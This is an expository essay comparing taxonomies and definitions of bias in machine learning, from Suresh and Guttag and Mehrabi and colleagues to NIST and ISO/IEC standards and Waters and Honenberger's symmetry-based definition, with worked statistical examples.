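Mehrabi and colleagues aimed to collect definitions rather than plan remedies. The first version of their survey listed 23 types of bias, combining Suresh and Guttag's five sources with types from research on statistics, social media and the web. In a later revision, they cut the list to 19. They made Simpson's paradox (a trend reversing when groups are combined) a subtype of aggregation bias. They dropped observer bias (researchers' expectations affecting their results), funding bias (reporting results that please a sponsor) and cause-effect bias (mistaking correlation for causation).

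The revised survey groups types of bias by the link in a feedback loop where each has most effect. Data shape an algorithm, the algorithm influences its users, and the users produce new data. The survey places seven types on the link from data to algorithm, five on that from algorithm to user, and seven on that from user to data. For example, people mostly click on the first few results in a search engine. The engine then uses these clicks as evidence of what people want, so the top results become even more popular whether or not they are the best.

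Many of the 19 types are not faults in a model. The "longitudinal data fallacy", for example, is an analyst's mistake of treating a changing group as if it were the same people over time. Comments on Reddit became shorter on average, although the members who joined in each year wrote longer comments over time. Suppose 100 early members increase their average from 40 words to 50, while 300 newcomers start at 15 words and rise to 20. If everyone comments equally often, the site's average falls from 40 words to 27.5.

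Other types are differences between people. "Content production bias" includes differences in how men and women, or the young and the old, use language. Mehrabi and colleagues also use "social bias" in an unusual sense, to mean the influence of other people on our judgment, such as when a reviewer raises a harsh rating after seeing generous ones.

The loop helps show how a bias can reinforce itself, but it separates some related types. Mehrabi and colleagues call self-selection bias, as when a candidate's most enthusiastic supporters answer a poll, a subtype of sampling bias. Yet they place it on the link from user to data, and sampling bias on the link from data to algorithm.

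The loop may also be missing some links. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) adds one from data to user, as when people mistake a correlation for a cause, and one from user to user, as when somebody presents biased results to others. Mehrabi and colleagues' original list included an example of each, cause-effect bias and funding bias, but they later removed both. Their list got shorter while Suresh and Guttag's got longer, so the number of entries depends more on what each group chose to include than on how many kinds of bias exist.

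### New names for unnamed biases

The 2020 taxonomy by Hellström and colleagues is the broadest of the three, and was meant to cover the different meanings of "bias" in machine learning, including harmless ones. It sorts biases by the step in the process where they enter, with five types in "a biased world", five in data generation and three in learning. Hellström and colleagues then list nine statistical conditions for judging the finished model.

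Hellström and colleagues use "historical bias" as their general term for bias in the world, and the five types they name mostly concern text. In framing bias, for example, the wording of a text favours one opinion on a topic. They list five types of bias in data generation (specification, measurement, sampling, annotator and inherited bias) and three in learning (inductive, hyper-parameter and uncertainty bias). They say that their lists for the world and for data generation are not complete.

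They found that researchers sometimes described an important problem but called it only "bias", so they suggested five new terms, including specification bias, inherited bias and hyper-parameter bias. Specification bias comes from choosing what a model should take into account and predict. For example, a bank that wants to predict "creditworthiness" must first invent a definition of it. Inherited bias passes from one model to another, such as when a smile detector that works badly on old people supplies data for a second program. Hyper-parameter bias comes from settings that people choose instead of having the model learn them, such as when to stop training.

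Co-occurrence bias appears when a word occurs disproportionately often with a particular group. If c(o, g) is the number of times that word o appears with group g, the score for that group is:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) ÷ (the sum of c(o, g′) over all groups g′)

If "cooking" appears 60 times with "woman" and 40 times with "man", its score for women is 0.6. With two groups, a score above 0.5 counts as a lean towards that group. The measure uses an even split as the standard, whatever share of the cooking women actually do.

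The last new term, model bias, refers to bias in the finished model, as opposed to its causes. A cause may increase model bias, reduce it or leave it unchanged. For example, developers may require a model to make errors equally often for men and women. This requirement rules out some of the functions that training could otherwise produce, so it increases inductive bias to reduce model bias.

There is also no single test for model bias. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are suitable for a job. A perfect model accepts those 60 men and 40 women. Its error rate is zero for both groups, but it fails "demographic parity", which requires equal acceptance rates. It could satisfy parity only by accepting some unsuitable women or rejecting some suitable men.

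### Prejudiced annotators in the three schemes

In one hypothetical case, a company pays people to read old job applications and mark each one as suitable or unsuitable. These annotators underrate women, and a model trained on their marks does the same. In a second case, a company has no annotators and uses its managers' past hiring decisions as labels, but the managers were just as prejudiced. The three schemes classify the two cases as follows.

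| Scheme | Annotators' marks | Past hiring decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Suresh and Guttag | Measurement bias, arguably historical | Measurement bias, arguably historical |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | No exact match; discrimination, or a bias from user to data | Discrimination, or historical bias (from user to data) |
| Hellström and colleagues | Annotator bias, in data generation | Historical bias, in a biased world |

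Suresh and Guttag class annotators' cognitive biases as measurement bias because these biases affect how people measure the labels. For the same reason, they describe ratings of job candidates as a typical source of measurement bias. They also suggest that what Friedman and Nissenbaum call preexisting bias can correspond to historical bias when a data set reflects society's stereotypes. If an annotator underrates women because of a common stereotype, that bias could therefore count as both measurement bias and historical bias.

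None of the 19 definitions in Mehrabi and colleagues' revised survey specifically covers annotators. Mehrabi and colleagues class human prejudice as "discrimination", a separate source of unfairness, and reserve "bias" for problems of data collection, sampling and measurement. They concede that one could also call prejudice a bias, and their definition of historical bias seems broad enough to include it. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* places annotation on the link from user to data in the loop.

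Only Hellström and colleagues clearly separate bias in past decisions from bias in annotation. If a manager rejects a woman because of her sex, and the company later uses that decision as a label, the bias is historical. If the same manager labels her application for a training set with the same prejudice, it is annotator bias. The distinction has some practical use, though it may seem arbitrary. A company can train or replace its annotators before they start, but it can't change past decisions and would have to get new labels. Suresh and Guttag's single category is also useful, because in both cases the label is at fault and collecting more of the same won't help.

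The example also shows why it is risky to look only at the finished model. Most of the nine conditions compare a model's output with the recorded labels, so a model that copied the annotators perfectly would have an error rate of zero for both men and women and would seem unbiased by those tests. Hellström and colleagues say this shows only that the model is no more or less biased than the people it learned from. Demographic parity might reveal the problem because it ignores the labels, but it would also label a fair model biased if a larger share of men than women really were suitable.

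### Why the schemes disagree

The schemes disagree partly because they divide biases on different principles. Suresh and Guttag classify by the stage at which a harm arises, and Mehrabi and colleagues by the link in the loop that a bias affects most. Hellström and colleagues also follow the stages of development, but they start from the world outside and divide some stages by the form a bias takes. Two people can therefore agree about what went wrong and classify it differently without either being mistaken. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness Metrics in Machine Learning* (2024) gives evaluation bias as an example. Researchers usually group it with biases of the algorithm, because it affects how people develop models. A 2022 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC groups it with biases of data, because the fault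 is in the test data.

The classifications also disagree because their categories overlap. Suresh and Guttag write that theirs are "not mutually exclusive", and Mehrabi and colleagues call their definitions "intertwined". For example, Suresh and Guttag treat arrest records as a case of measurement bias, because arrests depend on patrols as well as on crime. Hellström and colleagues discuss a similar case under sampling bias, because the data contain too many arrests from heavily patrolled places. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first suggests looking for a better measure of crime than arrests, while the second might lead someone to rebalance the records.

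The schemes also set different limits on what counts as bias, which continues the earlier dispute about whether bias has to be unfair. Suresh and Guttag include only sources of harm. Mehrabi and colleagues focus mainly on unfairness, but they also include analysts' errors that need not be unfair to anyone. Hellström and colleagues include biases that are necessary or even good, since nobody can build a model without deciding what it should predict. They imagine annotators who approve loans for a disadvantaged group "too often" out of kindness, and say that in some contexts this could be a good annotator bias. Suresh and Guttag could list it only if they showed that it harmed somebody.

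Some of these disagreements are more serious than others. A bias can have a stage, a place in a loop and a form at once, so schemes that divide biases in these different ways are compatible as long as authors state which division they are using. How broadly to define "bias" is partly a matter of choice. Overlap between categories is a bigger problem, because two people using the same scheme can still disagree about where a case belongs.

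### The case for overlapping categories

Suresh and Guttag defend their list by arguing that treating each source as distinct makes the sources "less confusing and easier to tackle", even if a real case involves several. Doctors likewise distinguish diabetes from high blood pressure, even in a patient who has both, because they need different treatments. A facial analysis program may have been trained on too few images of dark-skinned women, and its developers may have failed to notice because the test images also included too few. Adding training images would improve the program, but only a better test would reveal the same fault in the next program.

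*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reviews work on programs that suggest films, products and the like. It uses only four of the list's seven sources (historical, representation, measurement and evaluation bias) because they are the most relevant to feedback loops. Other researchers, however, had already listed seven biases specific to such programs, including popularity bias and position bias.

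The defence is weaker when people use categories to count things. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) sorts 95 papers by whether they deal with bias in models, in data, or from "users", meaning the decisions people make while planning and designing software. The counts are 64, 34 and 13, which total 111, so some papers must be in more than one category. Researchers may neglect human decisions, but those decisions also determine what data a model learns from and how it works, so part of the difference in counts may come from how the categories divide the subject. The paper also uses "model bias" to mean bias that the model introduces, whereas Hellström and colleagues use it to mean any bias in the finished model.

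Even with a good set of categories, a developer still has to work out which one applies. According to Suresh and Guttag, a developer needs to know about past discrimination in the field to recognise historical bias, and needs some idea of which groups might differ and why to recognise aggregation bias. The co-worker with the hiring model had no test for biased labels and no reason to suspect them. He learned that a shortage of data on women was not the problem only after he added more and saw no change.

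## Terms shared by social science and computing, 2019 to 2022

A developer can trace a bias to a stage of development only after somebody has decided that the model's behaviour is a problem. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) examined how researchers make that decision by reading 146 papers on bias in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computing that deals with human language. Many did not explain why the behaviour described as biased was harmful, or to whom.

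The term "racial bias" referred to at least three different findings. Word embeddings placed names associated with African Americans closer to unpleasant words than names associated with European Americans. Programs that judge the emotion in a text scored sentences differently depending on which kind of name they contained. Programs that detect offensive language rated tweets as more offensive when they had features of African-American English. The first two findings concern text about Black people, and the third concerns text written by them. Fixing either problem could leave the other unchanged.

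Computing also shares other terms with law, sociology, medicine and statistics, which causes similar trouble. A researcher who treats two of these terms as synonyms may choose the wrong remedy.

### Allocative and representational harm

Blodgett and colleagues sorted the papers using the distinction between allocative and representational harm, which Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and two colleagues drew in 2017. Allocative harm is the withholding of resources or opportunities. In *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, Edenberg and Wood (2023) give the example of a woman who gets a lower credit limit than her husband although they share a financial history. Representational harm is unfair portrayal. One of Crawford's examples is calling men "athletes" and women "female athletes", which treats men as the norm, although the phrase itself doesn't deprive anyone of a job or a loan.

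The same behaviour can cause both harms. An early version of Suresh and Guttag's list, in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), describes a search engine that disproportionately showed advertisements about criminal records when people searched for African American names. If this led lenders to turn down Black applicants, the harm would be allocative. Even if no lender saw the advertisements, they would still spread a stereotype.

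Allocative harms are easier to measure than representational harms, because each one results from a separate decision that researchers can count, while representational harms build up slowly and affect many people a little. According to Edenberg and Wood, Crawford argued that most technical work on fairness dealt with allocative harm and neglected representational harm. Blodgett and colleagues found the reverse in language research, where 58 papers offered a way to measure or reduce stereotyping and four did so for allocative harm.

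Some harms are hard to assign to either kind. If a translation program works badly on one group's dialect, the group gets a worse service, which resembles being denied a resource. Blodgett and colleagues nevertheless count differences in performance as representational harm. A later taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, summarised in Manerba's *Eliciting Discrimination Risks in Algorithmic Systems* (2024), puts "quality of service" harms in a separate category.

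### What the 146 papers set out to measure

Blodgett and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of NLP papers, for work available before May 2020 that contained "bias" or "fairness". They kept papers on social bias and discarded those that used the word in other senses, such as inductive bias and media bias. They then followed citations in both directions to find papers the search had missed. In the final set, 54 papers (more than a third) dealt with word embeddings.

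For each paper, the survey recorded the motive (any reason given for studying the problem) separately from the technique (the method proposed for measuring or reducing bias), and sorted both into the same six categories. One category, "questionable correlations", covers links between a system's behaviour and language associated with a group, such as an emotion score that changes with a person's name.

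| Category | Papers with this motive | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or no reason | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

Many papers appear in several rows, so the columns add up to more than 146. The 23 papers with a vague motive or none make up 16% of the total. One of them warned that biased embeddings implicate language programs "in scaling up social injustice", but did not explain what the injustice was or how the programs contributed to it. Blodgett and colleagues also found that 32% of the papers had no apparent moral concern and often focused on performance instead. One such paper said that too many masculine forms in the training data caused errors in a translation program.

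Motives and methods differed most clearly on allocative harm. Thirty papers mentioned it as a reason for their work, but the appendix shows that only two of them proposed a technique for it. The other two techniques came from papers with vague motives. Six of the 30 were surveys or frameworks, which need not measure anything, leaving 22 that named allocative harm but measured a different harm. One of these warned that biased embeddings could lead a CV filter to discriminate against women, then measured stereotypes in the embeddings. Only a test of the filter could show whether those stereotypes affected who got an interview.

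The count of vague papers is less certain, because it depends on how much explanation a reader expects. Blodgett and colleagues report no measure of how often independent readers agreed. One of the two papers they quote to illustrate vague motives appears in their appendix under questionable correlations instead. They also left ten entries to a competition on gendered pronouns out of the vague category, reasoning that such papers could hardly be expected to discuss what bias is, so a stricter count might have been higher.

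### Overlapping terms

The table below lists terms that researchers often use interchangeably or in several senses. For each term, it gives a case that shows whether the difference matters.

| Terms | Meanings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, selection and population bias | Often three names for a sample whose make-up differs from the population's | In a city where 50% of people are under 40, 80% of an app's users are. All three names fit. |
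| Selection bias and representation bias | A skewed sample; too few examples of a group for a model to work well on it | A random sample of 1,000 contains 50 people from a group that is 5% of the population. The sample isn't skewed, but 50 may be too few. |
| Representation bias and representational harm | Too few examples of a group; an unfair portrayal of it | A photo collection has 500 men and 500 women, but every woman is in a kitchen. It has enough women and still stereotypes them. |
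| Measurement bias | Errors of observation; a test that treats equally able people unequally; a poor stand-in | A scale that reads 2 kg too heavy for everyone has the first fault but not the second. |
| Historical bias and institutional discrimination | A property of data; the conduct of an organisation | A bank drops a discriminatory rule. The discrimination ends, but the bank's old records still reflect it. |
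| Discrimination | In law, unfair treatment; in machine learning, telling inputs apart | A spam filter that catches 99% of spam discriminates well and wrongs nobody. |
| Emergent bias and concept drift | A mismatch between a system and its use; a change over time in how inputs relate to the right answers | A bank puts a cash machine with written instructions where many people can't read. It suits them badly from the first day, which is emergent bias without drift. |
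| Social bias | Unequal treatment of groups; the influence of other people; another name for historical bias | A diner orders a dish because everyone else at the table did. Only the second sense applies. |

Some of these overlaps can lead people to the wrong remedy, but others are harmless. Hellström and colleagues mention a New Zealand passport machine that rejected an Asian man's photograph because it classified his eyes as closed, possibly because its developers had trained it on too few pictures of Asian men. Whether people call this sampling, selection or population bias, the obvious thing to try is adding more of those pictures.

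### Selection bias and representation bias

In the early version of their paper, Suresh and Guttag distinguish selection bias from representation bias mathematically. Let P be the distribution of cases in the population, P̂ the distribution in the training data, and D(P̂‖P) a measure of how far apart they are, which is zero if they match. Selection bias exists when D is greater than zero. Representation bias exists when the training data contain too few examples of some kind of case, which can happen even when D is zero.

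Suppose a model has to learn the average of some medical measurement in two groups, one of which is 5% of the population. Individuals in each group vary with a standard deviation of 10 units, so the typical error in an average from n people is 10 ÷ √n. A perfectly random sample of 1,000 would contain about 950 people from the larger group and 50 from the smaller:

larger group: 10 ÷ √950 ≈ 0.32

smaller group: 10 ÷ √50 ≈ 1.41

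The typical error is more than four times as large for the smaller group, although the sample matches the population. Neither estimate is statistically biased, but the estimate for the smaller group has a higher variance.

If the researchers instead sample 500 people from each group, the typical error is about 0.45 for both. This removes the smaller group's disadvantage but introduces a large selection bias, which matters if someone uses the sample to estimate the population average. If the true averages are 100 in the larger group and 120 in the smaller, the population average is 101, but the balanced sample gives 110 unless the researchers reweight it. A sample can therefore have either bias without the other, and introducing selection bias is one way to reduce representation bias.

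Not everyone uses the terms this way. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) defines representation bias as a group appearing more or less often in the data than in the population. Under that definition, the random sample has no representation bias and the balanced one has a lot, the opposite of what Suresh and Guttag would conclude. The glossary in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also ties representation bias to non-random sampling. In computer vision, the term can instead mean a shortcut in the data, such as a background that gives away what object is in the picture. Hellström and colleagues describe such a case, in which a program learns to recognise snowmobiles by the snow around them, but they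 call it sampling bias.

Zhioua and Binkytė (2023), in *Shedding Light on Underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in Machine Learning*, propose two new terms to remove the confusion. Both concern the gap between two groups on some measure, such as error rates:

sample size bias = gap with m examples − gap with unlimited examples

underrepresentation bias = gap with the actual group sizes − gap with the same total in the population's proportions

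Suppose a model trained on 1,000 people in the right proportions is wrong 8 percentage points more often for women than for men, and unlimited data would cut this gap to 1 point. The sample size bias is 7 points. If another sample of 1,000 has half as many women and produces a gap of 12 points, its underrepresentation bias is 4 points. The 5% group in a random sample is affected only by sample size bias.

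Zhioua and Binkytė then measured both biases on three standard data sets, including one about American defendants and one from a Dutch census. For each sample size, they typically drew 30 samples, trained a model on each and averaged the gaps. They report that collecting more examples of an underrepresented group typically increased discrimination. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* likewise finds that oversampling such groups can make models more biased against them. One possible reason is that the records put the group at a disadvantage, so a model trained on more of them learns that disadvantage better. If so, adding examples to correct representation bias worsens the effects of historical or measurement bias.

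### Three meanings of measurement bias

In epidemiology, measurement bias, also called observational or information bias, comes from errors in making observations. The cause may be a badly calibrated instrument or an observer who sees what they expect to see. Hellström and colleagues found that papers on machine learning rarely mentioned such errors, although a dictionary of epidemiology lists 37 types of bias that may affect data.

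Psychometricians, who study mental tests, ask whether a test works in the same way for different groups. It is biased if people with the same ability tend to get different scores because of their group:

P(score | ability, group) ≠ P(score | ability)

A mathematics question about cricket may fail this test, because pupils who know the game find it easier than equally able pupils who don't. A difference in average scores is not enough to show bias in this sense, since the groups may differ in ability.

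In machine learning, the term usually refers to a poor stand-in. Suresh and Guttag, for example, describe using prescriptions for pain medication to measure how much pain patients feel. Three imaginary hospitals that do this show how the meanings differ.

| Hospital | Epidemiology | Psychometrics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty pump records every dose as 10% too high | Biased | Not biased, since equal pain still gives equal records | Hardly biased, since a model can learn to allow for it |
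| For equal pain, doctors give men 60 mg and women 45 mg, and the records are correct | Not biased as a record of doses | Biased | Biased |
| Every patient gets 50 mg whatever their pain | Not biased as a record of doses | Not biased | Biased, since the dose says nothing about pain |

A new pump would solve only the first hospital's problem. The second hospital could correct for the difference between men and women if it knew how large the difference was. The third needs a different measure of pain, such as asking the patients.

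### Historical bias and institutional discrimination

Schwartz and colleagues give "institutional or historical bias" as another name for systemic bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives "social", "life" and "structural" bias as other names for historical bias. Social scientists have reason to object to treating these terms as synonyms, because most of these words describe how a society works, while historical bias describes data in relation to what somebody wants a model to do.

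Institutional discrimination occurs when an organisation's rules or habits put a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a bank might lend only to people who have lived at the same address for ten years, which excludes most recent immigrants. If the bank drops the rule, the discrimination ends at once. But its old records still contain few immigrants who got a loan, so a model trained on them may continue to turn immigrants down. Conversely, a new company with no records and no AI can discriminate against wheelchair users by putting its only office up a flight of stairs.

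Structural discrimination arises from several institutions together. A landlord may require a credit history, a lender may require a permanent address, and an employer may require both. Each rule might be defensible alone, but a newcomer who lacks one of these things cannot easily get the others. People use "systemic" both for structural discrimination and for discrimination within one institution. A developer can reweight or relabel data to reduce historical bias in a model, but that does not change the landlord's or the employer's rules.

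Historical bias also depends on what people want from a model, as Suresh and Guttag show with image searches for "CEO". In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Search results with the same share of women would have been accurate, and biased only if people did not want them to match that share. Google changed its results to show more women. Hellström and colleagues make a similar point about loans. A model should copy a bank's prejudices if it is meant to predict the bank's decisions, but not if it is meant to advise the bank. The same records can therefore be suitable for one purpose and biased for another, although the bank's own discrimination exists whether or not anybody builds a model.

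### NIST's three categories

Schwartz and colleagues tried to bring these vocabularies together. They divide AI bias into systemic bias, which comes from institutional practices; statistical and computational bias, which comes from unrepresentative samples and algorithmic faults such as overfitting; and human bias, which comes from systematic errors in how individuals and groups think. When NIST released the final version in March 2022, it illustrated the scheme with an iceberg that had technical biases above the water and human and systemic biases below. The emphasis on society was the main change from the draft.

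The scheme helps to correct the assumption that better data and algorithms will solve the whole problem. Schwartz and colleagues think people overlook systemic bias, but it is the category they develop least. Of the 51 terms in the document's diagram, 24 are statistical or computational, 24 are human and only three are systemic ("historical", "societal" and "institutional"). They say that the list is not exhaustive.

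Of the three categories, "systemic" and "human" describe what causes a bias, while "statistical" describes the kind of error that results. If managers underrate women and a model learns from their ratings, the bias is human because the managers are prejudiced, and statistical because the ratings measure ability poorly. If the company has always rated people this way, the bias is also systemic. Schwartz and colleagues want people to study how such biases interact, so the overlap need not be a mistake, but it prevents anyone from using the categories to count biases.

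The glossary has smaller problems. It gives "emergent bias" and "concept drift" one definition, and "inherited bias" and "error propagation" another. It defines "annotator reporting bias" as relying on automation instead of looking for information oneself, which need not involve annotators. The diagram lists cognitive bias next to anchoring and confirmation bias, although both are kinds of cognitive bias.

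Schwartz and colleagues left the harder questions to later work, including how to measure a system's effects on society and how to audit it. They also could not point to a single legal test. Under the federal guidelines they quote, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 38% of female ones, the ratio is 76%, which is below that threshold. But American appeal courts disagree about whether a difference must be large as well as statistically significant. With 50,000 applicants of each sex, the difference between hiring rates of 50% and 49% would be statistically significant, although the ratio is 98%. Comparing groups can also miss discrimination against disabled people, who may each need a different adjustment. Schwartz and colleagues' document is voluntary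 guidance and has no legal force.

### International and European standards

The main international document is *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC. It defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups in comparison to others, where treatment includes predictions and representations as well as decisions. Bias in this sense need not be unfair, and some of it is necessary, according to the introduction, so the report uses "unwanted bias" for the kind that developers should deal with.

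This differs from an older ISO definition for statisticians, quoted by Schwartz and colleagues, in which bias is the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth. A tool that rates every candidate half a star too low is biased under the older definition but not under the newer one, because it treats everyone alike. A tool that correctly gives experienced candidates higher ratings is biased only under the newer definition, though few people would want to change the tool. The 2021 report also lists "statistical bias" as a type of data bias, whereas NIST puts it in a category that includes algorithms.

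The 2021 edition is still current. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it in December 2023 as *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making*. However, *Standardised bias?*, an article on European standards and the EU's AI Act, points out that the European documents on bias that draw on ISO documents are technical recommendations or specifications, not standards.

A European standard on managing bias was still a draft in November 2026, the date of the English version listed in *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) had set the last quarter of 2026 as the target for key standards under the AI Act. The draft covers bias in data and bias from the design of algorithms. It includes bias "unwanted by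 the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", so the companies that make and use a system partly decide what counts as unwanted bias. A hiring tool's specification might ask for candidates who resemble past employees, most of whom were men. The companies would then have got what they specified, so the standard would need another ground, such as the AI Act, for calling the result unwanted.

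### The objection that precise terms neutralise the word

Edenberg and Wood object to definitions that make bias morally neutral. They mainly criticize Danks and London's "deviation from a standard", though the ISO/IEC definition is open to the same objection. Because no system can meet every standard, they fear that a company will dismiss people who ask for an unbiased system "as if people were calling for round squares", although those people usually want an end to racism, sexism and other prejudice.

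American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Edenberg and Wood report that its scores were only slightly less predictive for Black men than for white men, so by one statistical standard it had little bias. Yet it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk much more often than white ones. A defender of the program could truthfully call it almost unbiased without addressing those errors. Manerba describes a related danger, "ethical shopping", in which developers choose whichever taxonomy of harms requires them to change the least. Helen Nissenbaum, who helped write the 1996 classification, has since called attempts to "solve" bias a "seductive diversion" from asking whether anyone should build a system at all.

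Edenberg and Wood still see great value in precision about who suffers from a bias and where in development it arises. They also consider talking about justice instead of bias, but admit that people disagree about justice too, and that this disagreement could become another excuse for doing nothing. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, they answer that people with different theories of justice still agree on some clear cases, such as the wrongness of racial discrimination, and that society can act on those without settling the rest.

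The best reply to their objection is that people can't choose a remedy without distinguishing between causes. As Suresh and Guttag's hiring example showed, more data on women does not help a model that learned from prejudiced ratings. If a company responds to every accusation of bias by promising more diverse data, critics who can't tell prejudiced ratings from a shortage of examples will have trouble explaining when more data won't help. Vague terms can therefore help a company avoid responsibility, as neutral ones can.

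The objection is a persuasive criticism of neutral definitions, at least in public debate, but it is not a reason to avoid separating causes. Suresh and Guttag separate them and still define each one as a source of harm. Blodgett and colleagues also combine precision with moral judgment. Their main recommendation is that researchers state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

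Their case study is African-American English. Four of the papers they discuss report only that language programs work less well on it. Two others, on detecting offensive language, also explain why this matters. Websites may remove harmless tweets by its speakers, who may then have to change how they write to take part. In one of these papers, Sap and colleagues told annotators what dialect a tweet might be in before asking whether it was offensive. The annotators were then significantly less likely to label tweets with features of African-American English as offensive, which suggests that the labels were part of the problem and that better instructions could reduce it.

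## Attempts to settle what bias means, 2022 to 2026

Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to explain in each paper which behaviour was harmful and to whom. Other writers have looked for a definition that all the papers could share. The philosopher Thomas Kelly linked bias to broken symmetry in his 2022 book *Bias*, and two researchers at Morgan State University based a definition for AI on this idea. A group of computer scientists proposed two formulas instead. Others have written controlled vocabularies, which are fixed lists of terms and their meanings.

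### Bias as a broken symmetry

Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, trace the idea that bias is broken symmetry through Kelly's book. Kelly starts from the view that bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, which makes it bad by definition. But people also call a coin biased, without blaming it, because heads and tails should be interchangeable and aren't. Kelly then finds broken symmetry in typical blameworthy cases too. For example, a referee is biased if the decision on the same tackle would have been different had the teams swapped shirts.

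Waters and Honenberger therefore define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard", whether or not the violation causes harm. This definition goes further than the passage they quote from Kelly, which describes only what "paradigmatic instances" of bias "typically" involve.

The definition works only if somebody specifies what has to be symmetrical. A fair coin gives at least seven heads in ten tosses about 17% of the time. Such a run is unbiased if the standard is equal chances, but biased if the standard is equal numbers of heads and tails. The same question applies to a lottery for school places that happens to favour one neighbourhood.

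Waters and Honenberger prefer this definition to Danks and London's "deviation from a standard", which they think covers too much. Any crime deviates from the standard of legal behaviour, and an athlete who fails a tryout deviates from the standard for joining the team, but nobody would call the crime or the performance biased. The symmetry definition seems to exclude both cases, since a law against burglary, for example, does not require burglars to treat two things alike.

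However, Waters and Honenberger use "symmetry" so broadly that their definition may still count the athlete's case as bias. For example, they describe a language model's miscount of the letter R in "strawberry" as an asymmetry between the model's answer and reality. If that mismatch is a broken symmetry, then so is a mismatch between a sprinter's time and the qualifying time, and the new definition covers about as much as the old one.

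They could avoid this by limiting symmetry to things that ought to be interchangeable, such as two faces of a coin or two teams. The strawberry mistake would no longer count as bias, which arguably matches how most people use the word. Statistical bias would still count, because a tool that rates every candidate half a star too low breaks the balance between overestimates and underestimates.

### Error, inequality and process biases

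Since an asymmetry can be harmless, Waters and Honenberger also need to explain when one is a problem. They give three possible reasons for objecting to a bias:

- An error bias makes part of a system a less accurate picture of what it is supposed to represent. A transcription program first built for courts might mishear ordinary words as legal terms.
- An unfair inequality bias distributes something unfairly between people or groups, including attention and favourable portrayal as well as money or jobs.
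- A process bias departs from a valid ideal of how to reason or proceed, such as the rules of probability. Nurses show it if they trust a diagnostic machine over doctors more than the evidence justifies, or if they ignore the machine because they are tired of maintaining it.

People can object to one bias for several of these reasons. Waters and Honenberger say that Amazon's recruiting tool had an error bias, because it wrongly linked gender to qualification, and an inequality bias, because it treated candidates differently. (Whether the link was an error depends on what the tool was estimating, as with any statistical bias.) They also imagine a food charity that has a policy of ranking requests by need and then by distance, but puts requests from certain places last however urgent they are. The charity violates its own procedure and perhaps also a principle of equal treatment. Waters and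 Honenberger compare this to an act that violates both a legal right and a human right, where it helps to know which rights are at stake before deciding what to do.

*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, presented error, inequality and process biases as three kinds of asymmetry. They did not work well as separate kinds. The 2025 version concedes that "inequality bias" technically covers every bias, since inequality is another word for asymmetry. It also reclassifies inductive bias from an example of unequal treatment, of theories rather than people, to a departure from some ideal of processing. The 2025 version treats the three as reasons to object to a bias, which is an improvement because more than one reason can apply to the same bias.

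The earlier version also compares this scheme with one by Thilo Hagendorff and Sarah Fabi, who argued in *Why we need biased AI* (2023) that some biases make AI systems better. They distinguished three main senses of AI bias: cognitive biases, violations of fairness standards and inductive biases. Cognitive biases roughly match process biases, and violations of fairness match unfair inequality biases. Waters and Honenberger point out that the three senses leave out plain error. If a model underestimates every patient's blood pressure by ten points because of a faulty sensor, the error affects all patients equally and need not involve bad reasoning, so it doesn't clearly fit any of the three.

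Hagendorff and Fabi had also suggested what all biases have in common, saying that any bias can be described as a distortion, a tendency towards some value, a presetting, a deviation from a standard or a reduction of variety. Waters and Honenberger reply that these features need not occur together. A noisy sample, for instance, distorts the truth without leaning towards any particular value. The criticism is fair, because a list joined by "or" does not explain why its items belong together.

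Both pairs of authors agree that AI systems need some biases, but Waters and Honenberger add that an engineer who defends a bias has to show that it suits the problem. In the earlier example of eight possible CVs, one of the four rules that fit the known answers gets both remaining CVs wrong, which may be worse than making no prediction. Similarly, accepting more statistical bias in return for less variance makes sense only until somebody finds a model with less of both.

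### Whether symmetry settles disputes

Two of Waters and Honenberger's examples show how much can depend on the definition of bias. In both, a language model's embeddings link a word more strongly to "male" than to "female". When the word is "prostate", Waters and Honenberger call the difference acceptable and recommend doing nothing. When the word is "doctor", they call it unacceptable and recommend finding the source and correcting it.

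Most people would probably agree with both verdicts. But the two asymmetries have the same form, so the definition can't distinguish them. The difference comes from a judgment that it is unfair to associate doctors with men. A historian who wants a model of 1950s newspapers to reflect who practised medicine at the time could accept the definition and still want to keep the association. Waters and Honenberger might agree, since they say historical bias in loan records is acceptable if the purpose is to describe the past.

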